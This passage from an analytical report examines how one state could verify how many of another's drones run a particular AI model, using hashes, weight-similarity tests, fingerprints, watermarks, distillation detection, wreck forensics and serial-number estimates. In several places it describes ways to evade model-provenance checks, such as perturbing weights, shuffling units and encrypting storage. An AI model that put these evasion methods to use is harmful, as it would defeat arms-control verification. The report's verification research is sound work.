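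A might learn more from the communications than from the building. To run the detector remotely, B would need to send video from each drone to the server and commands back, often through jamming. A's forces could detect some of those radio signals near the front, but the signals alone would not show which model the server was running.

The 3,000 drones with M on board can fly without a data centre, and a single rented accelerator is enough to update a compact detector. Even if A found every hidden data centre in B and persuaded B to close them all, those drones could still attack the next day.

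## Can the same model be recognised in different weapons?

Engineers adapt models to new terrain, compress them for cheaper chips and train smaller models to imitate them. Two drones can therefore run different files that both came from M, so A has to decide how much M can change before it counts as a different model.

### Four counts of one fleet

Suppose that only 1,200 of the 3,000 drones with M on board hold the file exactly as the developer made it. Another 1,000 hold a version that B fine-tuned on pictures of vehicles in snow, and 800 hold a compressed version with 4-bit weights. A further 2,000 of B's drones carry a student, meaning a smaller model that B trained on M's outputs. With these invented figures, the count depends on the definition:

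| What counts as M | Drones added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The identical file | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Fine-tuned versions as well | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Compressed versions as well | 800 | 3,000 |
| Students as well | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Under the narrowest definition, B could reduce the count to zero by fine-tuning M slightly and reinstalling it, so a treaty would need a broader definition. A might also care about all 5,000 for its own reasons, for example if it has discovered a paint pattern that makes M overlook tanks. The fine-tuned and compressed versions probably share that weakness, and the student models may too.

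A definition based on ancestry can also be too broad. M may be a fine-tuned version of a public detector that crop-spraying drones and some of A's own weapons also use. Counting everything with the same base model would include those drones and weapons.

### Identical files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It works through the file in blocks of 64 bytes and scrambles each block together with the result so far, so a change anywhere in the file affects the final value. Changing one weight from 0.40 to 0.41 will unpredictably change about half of the 256 bits.

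If a file from a drone has the same SHA-256 hash as M, it is almost certainly M. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely, and nobody has published a way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given one.

A hash mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere. The drone may run an unrelated model, or it may run M in a file that B saved in another format or converted for another chip. B could also cheat by changing the last bit of a different weight on each drone, which would give 3,000 drones 3,000 different hashes without noticeably affecting how they fly or attack.

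Hashing each layer separately helps a little. Engineers who fine-tune a model often leave its early layers unchanged, and those layers would still match. But no layers would match if B rounds all the weights or makes a tiny change in every layer.

For any of these checks, A must either have the model file, perhaps recovered from a wreck, or trust hardware in the drone that signs a hash of what the drone has loaded.

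### Comparing the weights

Training normally starts from random weights, and traces of them remain even after long fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from the same weights.

A neural network calculates intermediate values, called hidden units. Engineers can change the order of these units without changing the network's output, as long as they move the connecting weights too. In unrelated models the order is arbitrary, so shuffling the units of one model shouldn't make it less similar to the other. The test shuffles them 99 times and measures the similarity each time. If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffled ones, the models are probably related, because unrelated models would produce this result only once in 100 times. A more powerful version pairs each unit with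 the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the two units in each pair are in the same position.

The team compared 21 language models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been fine-tuned on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. A tester can also set the false alarm rate in advance. If they accept only results that unrelated models would produce once in a million tries, they will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a million.

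B could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares two sets of internal values that B would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. If both sets lead to the same pairing of units, the models are related. This test also found every related pair, even when the team had retrained one of a model's layers from scratch. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked consistent with chance.

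These experiments covered only language models. The same idea should work for image detectors, whose internal channels engineers can also reorder. Rounding the weights to 4 bits should leave much of the similarity intact, but both assumptions need testing on the small detectors that drones use.

A positive result also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The test can't find B's 2,000 drones that run the student model, because the student has its own random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent.

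With the developer's help, A could test for descent without seeing the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that language models memorise data from late in training most strongly. If a suspect model also shows stronger memorisation of M's later training examples than of the earlier ones, it probably descends from M. The false-alarm rate is again exact, but the test is fairly expensive to run and needs M's training data, which developers are often reluctant to share.

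### Fingerprints based on behaviour

For a behavioural fingerprint, A feeds chosen images to the suspect model and looks at the answers. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, start with a picture that the original model classifies confidently, for example as a truck. They find the smallest change to the pixels that makes the model give a different label, and then exaggerate it:

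fingerprint = original picture + τ × smallest change

The factor τ is greater than 1. If τ is only just above 1, a little fine-tuning may be enough to make the model label the fingerprint a truck again. If τ is too large, unrelated models will also change their labels. The suspect model's score is the share of fingerprints to which it gives the same label as the original model.

An object detector can report several objects in one picture, so *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of pictures instead of single pictures. For each group, the researchers slightly alter ten pictures until the original model reports the same kinds of object in all of them. An unrelated model should report different objects from one picture to the next. The full fingerprint is ten such groups.

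Yang and colleagues tested their method on 120 modified copies of a small image classifier and 120 unrelated models. Geng and colleagues used 50 modified copies of a detector and 50 unrelated detectors for each set of pictures. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Pruning means removing the less important weights.

| Model and pictures | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Distilled student |
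|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ten kinds of object (Yang and colleagues) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Detector, pets (Geng and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Detector, PASCAL VOC everyday scenes (Geng and colleagues) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Detector, COCO everyday scenes (Geng and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Both methods usually recognise a fine-tuned copy. Student models distilled from the detector are much harder to recognise, and on the pet pictures the test was hardly better than guessing. Geng and colleagues had more success with classifiers that had been turned into detectors by replacing their final layers, where the AUC was close to 1 on all three sets of pictures. This matters for drones, because adapting a public classifier is a common way to build a detector.

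These experiments used the models closest to those in current weapons. The classifier, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, and the detector, Faster R-CNN, does the same job as the compact detectors on drones. But neither team tested military models, copies with fewer bits per weight, or the faster YOLO detectors that are popular on small devices.

A cannot work out from an AUC alone how many unrelated models it would wrongly flag as derived. If the scores of derived and unrelated models follow bell curves of equal width, and A is willing to wrongly flag 5% of unrelated models, it would recognise roughly 90% of derived models with an AUC of 0.98, but only about a quarter with an AUC of 0.76.

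These percentages apply to models rather than drones. If all 2,000 student drones hold the same file, A can confirm this with a hash and needs to test the student only once. But one wrong test result would then change the count from 5,000 to 3,000, and testing more drones with the same file wouldn't correct it.

The evidence on compressed models comes from much larger systems. *SIF* (2026) tested fingerprints on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. After compression to 8 bits per weight, 89% of the fingerprints still matched, but at 4 bits only 49% did. A 49% match may still be enough to identify a model if unrelated models match almost none of the fingerprints.

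### Watermarks

A watermark is an identifying mark that the developer adds on purpose. *TinyMLOps* (2022) distinguishes two types. A static watermark is a pattern in the weights, so A needs the model file to read it. A dynamic watermark is a trained response to secret inputs. For example, the developer could train a detector to report a bicycle whenever a certain chequered pattern appears in the corner of the picture. Neither type slows the model down or takes up extra memory, so both suit a drone's small computer.

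Watermarks of the second type have held up well in language models. *CTCC* (2025) found that three kinds of implanted response worked almost as often after compression to 8 or 4 bits. A method that used specially written prompts and left the model unchanged was noticeably weaker at 4 bits. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their implanted fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

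The developer has to add the watermark before B gets the model. If M comes from a company in A's own country, A could ask the company to add one. If B's defence ministry developed M, the only watermark would be B's own, and B would have no reason to explain how to read it.

### Recognising a student

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built specifically for students and applies it to small image classifiers. The method uses the student's weights to generate artificial pictures that the student classifies confidently. It then runs the same pictures through several possible teachers and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the student's.

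With 100 pictures, the two versions of the method picked the right teacher from four candidates 87% and 89% of the time on one set of models. On a harder set with three candidates, they were right 75% and 79% of the time. The method became unreliable when the student had learned more from ordinary labels than from the teacher. B could exploit this by having people label most of the images.

A multiple-choice test of this kind always picks a teacher, even if none of the candidates is the right one. A needs a yes-or-no answer about M, which is harder to get. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried both kinds of question on 19 language models that they had trained themselves. They measured how predictable each teacher's answers were to the student, compared with an earlier version of the same student:

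score = earlier version's average error − student's average error

A high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's answers. The right teacher scored highest of the four candidates for all 19 students. But when the test was used to determine whether any of the candidates was the teacher, it detected only 13 of the 19. It detected all 12 students of two models that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't.

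False alarms depended on how the researchers had set the threshold. When they had set it using other students of the same teacher, removing the real teacher from the list led to no false accusations in 19 cases, but there were five when the teacher was new to the test. A would probably face a new teacher, since B is unlikely to provide known students of M for setting the threshold. A would also need an earlier version of B's student, which it might have only if B had started from a public model.

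A watermark that passes from teacher to student would avoid the need for an earlier version. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tested one and had no false alarms with ten unmarked teachers or their students. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten models, so the experiment alone rules out only rates above about 26%, although the test is designed to keep the rate far lower. *Watermark Basins* (2026) checked its false alarms on a larger scale, with 100 watermark keys and 65 combinations of unmarked language models and settings, and the actual rates were close to the chosen ones.

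### Why copies of open models are hard to track

If M is an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI models in the United States with the House's China committee, notes that someone can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. It considers these versions far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

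A would learn very little from a download counter at the original website. B could equip all 10,000 of its drones from a single download, while a civilian company's servers might download the same file thousands of times. Copying the file also leaves no mark on the original. B's technicians can carry a 25-megabyte detector between workshops on a memory stick, without using the internet.

Civilian companies can be almost as hard to trace. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Airbnb said it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Alibaba would therefore have had no invoice or contract to show investigators. The public knows Airbnb uses Qwen because the company has talked about it,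 and an army would have far less reason to do so.

Closed weights leave more evidence. A developer that keeps M on its own servers can log every time someone reads or exports the file. If it sells M to B, the sale will also leave a contract and a delivery date. Theft may show up as an unusual data transfer, although this is more likely with a 5-gigabyte model than a 25-megabyte detector, and a skilled thief might delete the logs.

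The date B obtained the weights could be valuable, because B can't have fielded M before then. But B could equip any number of drones from one authorised or stolen copy. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that a developer may learn little after delivering a model, even to a customer it knows.

B could also try to reproduce a closed model by training on its answers. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that such attacks undermine attempts to stop the spread of military AI by keeping weights secret. They would focus more on the data that goes into models, especially personal data that could help an army find and track people. For A, an attack through the developer's service at least leaves a record of queries. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts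 to collect answers from American models. China rejects such accusations.

### Open models in military use

Most of the public evidence about DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces comes from procurement notices. IANS describes several that the House committees collected. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyberattack training facility. In January, the military had sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Qwen. A request in May listed four Chinese model families that had to run on an internal network without internet access.

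These notices are good evidence that the military wanted the models, and weaker evidence that it uses them. The committees didn't identify a live operation involving DeepSeek, and none of the notices that IANS describes is for a weapon. If a notice gives only the name of a model family, A also can't tell which file to look for, since each family includes many versions.

The best-known Chinese case involving Llama is ChatBIT, one of the command systems in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' survey. Researchers with links to the Chinese military fine-tuned it from one of Meta's openly available models. The evidence that it derives from Llama is strong because it comes from the researchers' own paper, but the paper shows only that they built and tested the system, not that any military unit relies on it. The American system Defense Llama also comes from Meta's model family, so defining "the same model"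 by ancestry could mean counting systems from rival armies together.

Research on drones is closer to A's question. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many from military institutions, and found that distillation was widespread (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support targeting decisions even without a radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations.

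The papers do not show that either model has been used in a weapon that is in service. If one were, the drone would carry a student model, the kind of copy that current tests recognise least reliably, and A would need a list of likely teacher models before it could begin testing.

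## What can be learned from captured and destroyed weapons?

To compare a drone's model with M, A needs a copy of the drone's software. B will not provide one, so A's best chance of getting one is to recover a drone that crashed or failed to explode. Wreckage also links a particular computer to a particular weapon, which customs entries and sales records rarely do.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

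Ukrainian officials say that since May 2026 Russia has been using the city of Zaporizhzhia to test drones that choose their own targets. On 6 July, about six Molniyas, a cheap type of Russian attack drone, flew towards the city together. One exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. In August, The New York Times reported that AI on board the drone had guided it. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas.

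The investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group was transmitting radio signals. A pilot steering by radio has to receive video and send commands, so both observations are evidence against radio control. Some drones in this war are steered through a fibre-optic cable instead, but investigators would probably notice the cable's spool in a largely intact wreck.

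Better evidence came from the Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said that the data was not encrypted, so experts could look at the stored pictures of the terrain and read in the code which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. The experts concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would pick the final target itself. That target was probably the propane tanks, according to dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft even though a person chose the petrol station.

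The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so its target can't be confirmed from where it exploded. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniyas that had not detonated and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed Jetson Orins. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so for that drone readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials, who know the weapons well but represent one side in the war.

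The fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November and found no credible evidence against it, but withheld a rating because it had no confirmation from Russian forces (Jackson 2026, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*). That is a demanding standard, since Russia is unlikely to confirm the story. It seems likely that Russia was flying Molniyas that selected their own targets, and somewhat less certain that one did so in the attack that killed these three people.

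Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these drones Russia had. Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July and has been testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, but so far both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. The fully autonomous Molniyas were therefore probably a small part of Russia's stock. However, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia tends to expand such projects only after they have worked in battle, so a good estimate from July could be far too low by the autumn.

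### The V2U, the Geran-2 and the S-71M

Investigators have found Jetson Orins in several other Russian weapons, but have published much less about the software.

The V2U attack drone has probably been in service since February 2025, and Russia used it much more from that May, according to SMG Conferences. Ukraine's database of recovered parts describes it as able to recognise objects, with "automatic targeting possible". Accounts of its radio equipment conflict. Defence Blog reported that Ukrainian military intelligence found a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly the drone. But CSIS cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

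Both accounts could be right if Russia builds more than one version. The modem doesn't affect A's count, which includes any drone that can select targets alone. But an analyst who looked for missing antennas would overlook V2Us with antennas. CSIS also reports that the drones keep flying under jamming, choose targets independently and coordinate in groups by recognising visual markings on each other. This behaviour is evidence of what the software can do, even if nobody has read its code.

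The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. In June 2025, the military electronics expert Serhii Flesh published photographs of one with a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes this as the first such find in Ukraine. The drone also had a radio control system. Days later, military intelligence described a Geran-2 marked MS001. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* lists 97 foreign parts from it, 65 of them American. The analysts inferred from the hardware that the Jetson allowed the drone to recognise targets and steer itself in the final seconds.

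Other Geran-2s carry a passive radar seeker, which guides the drone towards air-defence radars by detecting their signals. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) describes the seeker as a recent addition. A drone that homes on radar signals needs no image model and perhaps no Jetson. So even if A knew exactly how many Geran-2s Russia had, it would not know how many could run M.

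The same announcement covers the S-71M, an air-launched cruise missile, for which the evidence of AI is weakest. Ukrainian intelligence wrote only that the missile's Jetson Orin module "may indicate" the use of AI. Jackson mentions a report that the module handles terminal guidance, but Ukrainian intelligence has not confirmed this.

The module was more useful for establishing dates. According to The Insider, its markings show that it was made in March 2025, so Russia can't have completed the missile before then. The module must have passed from the factory through the intermediaries to Russia, into a missile and into Ukrainian hands within about 17 months, which is quick enough for the hardware in recent wrecks to reflect fairly recent purchases.

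### From a circuit board to a model

To establish that a wrecked drone ran M, investigators have to identify the computer, recover its software, find the model in it and compare that model with M. Any of these steps can fail.

The computer is usually the easiest part to identify. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* shows that the S-71M's chip still had the marking TE980M-A1, which identifies its type. But Oleksandr Ruvin, who directs a forensic research institute in Kyiv, says in UNN's *Control module, digital compass* that the Russians often erase numbers and manufacturers' names, so his staff have to use special methods to recover them. Ukraine could not trace the markings on three of the 97 parts from the MS001. Even without a label, a Jetson is easier to recognise than most parts because its layout is distinctive.

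Recovering the software is harder. A computer's working memory loses its contents when the power fails, so investigators need the permanent storage. The Orin Nano and Orin NX have very little built in, and the operating system and weights are normally on a separate memory card or small solid-state drive. The explosion can burn the card or drive or throw it far from the module, so a photograph of an intact Jetson doesn't mean that anyone has its software. If the memory chips survive on a broken board, a technician can remove them and read them directly, so investigators sometimes get the software from a module that no longer works.

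Encryption can make intact storage useless to investigators. Jetsons can encrypt their storage with a key that depends on a secret inside the processor, so someone who removes the memory chips gets only scrambled data. If the explosion has destroyed the processor, the key is gone. An undamaged drone is more promising because it must start without anyone entering a password, so it contains everything needed to unlock its files. Investigators could switch it on and look for a weakness while it runs, though this would be difficult on a well-configured Jetson, which would accept only approved software.

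The developers of the Molniya's software may have left out encryption because they were still changing the software every week. They now know that Ukraine read their files and reported the contents. Turning on encryption costs almost nothing per drone, so the next batch may be much less informative.

If the files are readable, investigators can look for the model, which engineers have usually converted for the drone's chip. A detector may output only "class 7, score 0.83", while a separate list shows that class 7 means a propane tank. If the list is missing, investigators can run the detector on thousands of labelled pictures and see which objects produce a 7. But if the detector was trained to recognise a rare type of radar and none of the pictures show one, that class would seem unused.

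Investigators could then compare the file with M, using hashes or fingerprints. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the experts read the target categories, but neither Meduza nor The Insider names a model or reports that anyone recovered its weights. If these were B's drones, A would have good evidence that they were autonomous weapons but would not know whether to include them in the count for M.

### Why Ukraine's database is not a count of weapons

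Ukraine's online database, War & Sanctions, lists foreign components found in weapons. The country's anti-corruption agency launched it with more than 2,000 components (NACP, 2023), and military intelligence now maintains it. Soldiers seize the weapons and research centres identify the parts. By 13 November 2026, the database listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons (War & Sanctions, *Foreign components in weapons*).

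Jackson searched for Nvidia as the manufacturer and found nine entries covering seven kinds of weapon, including the V2U, the S-71M, the Geran-2, the Lancet and several reconnaissance drones. The Molniya isn't among them, although Nvidia confirmed the modules in the photographs.

Jackson stresses that an entry is a record rather than a weapon. Each entry describes one kind of part in one kind of weapon, and it looks the same whether investigators have found that part once or five hundred times. For instance, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the drone's computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit and gives the manufacturer, its country and the date of publication, but no serial number or quantity. Nine entries out of 6,377 is about 0.14%, but this does not mean that 0.14% of Russian weapons contain an Nvidia computer, because a weapon may have one computer and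 dozens of catalogued transistors, sensors and voltage regulators.

Growth in the database is just as hard to interpret. It had 5,534 components on 2 March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), and 5,816 in August, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026), an increase of 282 in about five months. Over the next three months, it grew by 561, roughly three times the earlier pace. Russia's arsenal surely did not start growing three times as fast. Ukraine may have hired more analysts or published a backlog, and a few complicated missiles with a hundred parts each could account for much of the increase.

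A search for Nvidia also misses other computers that could run a detector. The database's list of manufacturers includes FriendlyELEC and Firefly, two Chinese companies that sell small computer boards, some with Rockchip processors. These boards may not run AI, since a drone can use one just to handle video or radio. But if B switched from Jetsons to these boards, the Nvidia entries would not show it.

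The database is better at showing when a part first appeared in a type of weapon and which companies made the part. Investigators can use that to look for the supplier. To count weapons, they need something that tells one drone from another, such as a serial number.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

If B numbers its drones in order, A can use a few wrecks to estimate how many B has made. Suppose A recovers five drones with the serials 112, 305, 431, 678 and 860. B has made at least 860, and probably more, because A is unlikely to have found the newest one. The 855 serials below 860 that A has not seen fall into five gaps, one below each recovered serial, averaging 171 numbers each. The gap between 860 and the true total should be about as long on average, so A adds 171 to 860 and estimates a total of 1,031.

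In general, with k serials of which the highest is m:

estimate = m + m/k − 1

The formula works well on average, but five serials leave a lot of uncertainty. If B had actually made about 1,560 drones, there would be a 5% chance that five randomly chosen serials were all 860 or lower. A could therefore be 95% confident only that the total lay between 860 and about 1,560. If A had 20 serials with the same maximum, the estimate would be 902 and the upper limit about 1,000.

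Allied economists used this kind of reasoning in the Second World War to estimate how many tanks Germany was building. In 1947, Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie compared the results with captured German records.

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

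The serial-number estimate was almost 40% too high for June 1940 but within about 10% in the other two months. The conventional estimates, based on sources such as agents and prisoners, were between four and nine times the actual figures.

The economists had to work out how the numbers were assigned before they could use them. Gearbox numbers were the most useful because they formed two unbroken sequences, while chassis numbers were more complicated. The economists could also use parts without individual serial numbers. Road wheels were marked with the number of the mould that shaped them, and the economists used 64 wheels from two Panther tanks to estimate that 270 Panthers were built in February 1944, compared with 276 in the records.

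Jetson serials would be much less useful than gearbox numbers, because Nvidia makes Jetsons for everyone, while Germany made those gearboxes for tanks. Suppose Nvidia numbered its modules consecutively and the highest of five serials from B's drones was 900,000. The formula would give an estimate of about 1.08 million modules made for the whole world. Manufacturers also often build a date or factory code into a serial, in which case the differences between numbers don't correspond to quantities.

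Modules also reach a drone factory in batches. If all five came from one box, their serials would be close together, and the other four would add little information to the first. The formula assumes five independent draws, so it would give A far too much confidence. However, neighbouring serials suggest a single purchase, which investigators could try to trace.

A would do better with a number that B's own factory puts on each drone, such as one on the airframe. But B may have two factories that each number their drones from 1 to 500. If A doesn't know this and finds five serials with a maximum of 480, it will estimate 575 drones when there are 1,000. B could also defeat the method with almost no effort by assigning random numbers and keeping the key in a spreadsheet.

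Even a perfect estimate would give only the total number of drones made so far, including those B had already used up. It would also not show how many of the drones carried M, unless B used a separate sequence for those.

Nobody outside Russia can yet check the method against production records for Shahed-type drones, as Ruggles and Brodie did for tanks. Russia keeps those records secret, and in November 2026 its security service, the FSB, also classified data on foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). The marking MS001 on the upgraded Geran-2 shows why isolated markings are of little use. It could equally be the name of the design or the first serial number in a sequence. If it were a serial number, the formula would give an estimate of one drone (1 + 1/1 − 1).

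Ukraine probably has much better data than it publishes. Defence Blog's *Ukraine provides evidence of Western tech in Russian weapons* describes documentation for American officials that included serial numbers from reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10. Analysts with hundreds of airframe serials, each with a date and place of recovery, could look for breaks in the numbering and estimate monthly production.

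### Which weapons investigators get to see

Wrecks are a biased sample of B's drones because a drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, like the two Molniyas that the reporters saw. If B fixed a faulty fuse, A would find fewer readable computers and might wrongly conclude that B was using M less.

Drones that A's forces bring down are another source of evidence, but how they fall depends on their software. Jamming can cut off a drone from the pilot who steers it by radio, and the drone may then land fairly intact, but the same jamming would not stop a drone that runs M on board. If M is new and unreliable, though, drones with M could crash more often than the rest.

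The effect on the numbers can be very large. Suppose B launches 1,000 drones in a month, and 300 of them carry M, the same proportion as in its stock. The recovery rates below are invented:

| | Drones with M recovered | Other drones recovered | Apparent share with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming brings down mostly piloted drones | 2% of 300 = 6 | 10% of 700 = 70 | 8% |
| M often fails in flight | 10% of 300 = 30 | 2% of 700 = 14 | 68% |

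The true share is 30% in both cases. Examining more wrecks would only make A more certain of the wrong answer. To correct the figure, A would need to know the recovery rate for each kind of drone, which it could perhaps estimate by tracking incoming drones on radar and recording which ones it later found.

B also chooses which drones to launch. It might save those with M for important targets or fly its oldest stock first, and either choice would make the launched drones unrepresentative of its stockpile. A model that is common on one front may be absent from the others. Ukraine reported the Molniya tests from Zaporizhzhia and the V2U from near Sumy, hundreds of kilometres away, so a team working in only one of these places would get a misleading picture of the whole army. Drones that attack cities are also easier to study than those that attack trenches, because investigators can search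 a city more safely than a field under fire.

The evidence is further biased by what governments choose to publish. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's military intelligence showed the S-71M's module to diplomats to encourage them to enforce sanctions. An American AI computer serves that purpose well, but another wreck with the same parts as earlier ones gives little reason for an announcement. Intelligence services may also hold back their best finds so that the enemy does not learn what they can read. A could avoid this bias in its own records by having its teams log every wreck they reach, including those with no computer and those too burnt to identify.

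## How precise an estimate do the combined records allow?

Customs records suggest how many modules B has bought, and wrecks suggest what share of its drones run M. Neither gives A the number it wants, but A can combine them by multiplying four figures:

fielded drones running M = modules acquired × share put into weapons × share of those running M × share not yet expended

Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. If B acquired 50,000 modules and put 20% of them into drones, it built 10,000 drones. If 40% of those run M, and B still has a quarter of that 40%, the answer is 1,000 drones. The formula assumes one module per drone. It also needs a fixed definition of M, because including fine-tuned copies of M or models distilled from it could change the answer severalfold.

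### What A knows about each factor

The ranges in this table are invented, but they are about as wide as the evidence described so far would justify.

| Factor | Range | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules acquired | 20,000 to 120,000 | Customs and sales records | Missing shipments, and values instead of quantities |
| Share put into weapons | 10% to 60% | Almost none | The trail usually ends with the first buyer inside B |
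| Share running M | 5% to 80% | Readable wrecks | Few of them, and not a random sample |
| Share not yet expended | 10% to 50% | Production figures minus launches | Both usually cover all drones, not just those with a module |

The share of modules put into weapons is the weakest of the four estimates, because A can't see the modules that went to universities or warehouse robots and so doesn't know the total. A could guess the share from the known buyers. A drone factory's purchase orders would be far better evidence, but B has strong reasons to keep those secret.

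### Multiplying the ranges

The lowest values multiply to 10 drones and the highest to 28,800. That range is too wide to be useful, but it is also too conservative, because the total reaches either end only if all four factors are at the same extreme at once. If each factor has a 5% chance of lying below its range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is one in 160,000.

A more reasonable method treats each range as a 90% interval, meaning that A thinks there is a 90% chance the true value lies inside it. The method also assumes that each quantity has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that A knows only to within some multiple, because the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

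The middle of each range is then the square root of the product of its lowest and highest values. For the modules, that is √(20,000 × 120,000), or about 49,000. The middle values of the three shares are 24.5%, 20% and 22.4%. Multiplying the middle number of modules by these shares gives about 537 drones.

The ends of each range differ from its middle by a factor of 2.45 for the modules, 2.45 for the share in weapons, 4 for the share running M and 2.24 for the share left. Independent errors partly cancel out, so A does not multiply these factors. It adds the squares of their logarithms and takes the square root:

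ln(combined factor) = √[(ln 2.45)² + (ln 2.45)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2.24)²] ≈ 2.04

The combined factor is e^2.04, or about 7.7. Dividing 537 by 7.7 gives about 70 drones, and multiplying gives about 4,100.

The lognormal curve fits shares imperfectly because it has no upper limit. Here it implies a 3% chance that more than 100% of the drones run M, which is impossible but makes little difference to the result.

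### Adding thirty wrecks

Suppose A recovers readable software from 30 drones with modules and finds M on 12 of them. If the wrecks are a random sample, the estimated share running M is 40%, with a 90% interval of about 27% to 55%. A can use this interval instead of the original 5% to 80%, which was so broad that it added almost no information.

The estimate becomes 220 to 4,800 drones, with a middle value of about 1,030. The top of the range has risen even though A knows more, because M turned out to be about twice as common as the old middle value. The range is still narrower in relative terms, since the top is now 22 times the bottom, compared with 59 times before.

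The next table shows how much further the range would shrink if A then learned one of the factors exactly, assuming that factor's true value is in the middle of its range.

| What A also learns exactly | 90% range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 220 to 4,800 | 22 |
| Share running M | 230 to 4,600 | 20 |
| Modules acquired | 290 to 3,600 | 12 |
| Share put into weapons | 290 to 3,600 | 12 |
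| Share not yet expended | 280 to 3,900 | 14 |
| Everything except the share running M | 720 to 1,500 | 2 |

Examining the wrecks reduced the portion of A's uncertainty that comes from the share of drones running M from 46% to 5% (measured by the variance of the logarithm). A thousand more wrecks would therefore do little to narrow the estimate, unless A also used them to learn something else, such as how many drones B has built. A now needs information about purchases, factories and stockpiles, which model fingerprints cannot supply.

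Whether a range of 220 to 4,800 is precise enough depends on what A needs to know. If a treaty allowed B 10,000 drones with M on board, A could be about 99% confident that B was complying. If the limit were 1,000, A would have roughly even odds of being right about whether B was complying. In the running example, B actually has 3,000 such drones, which is within the range, but A would estimate only about a one-in-eight chance that B had that many or more.

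### Where the assumptions could fail

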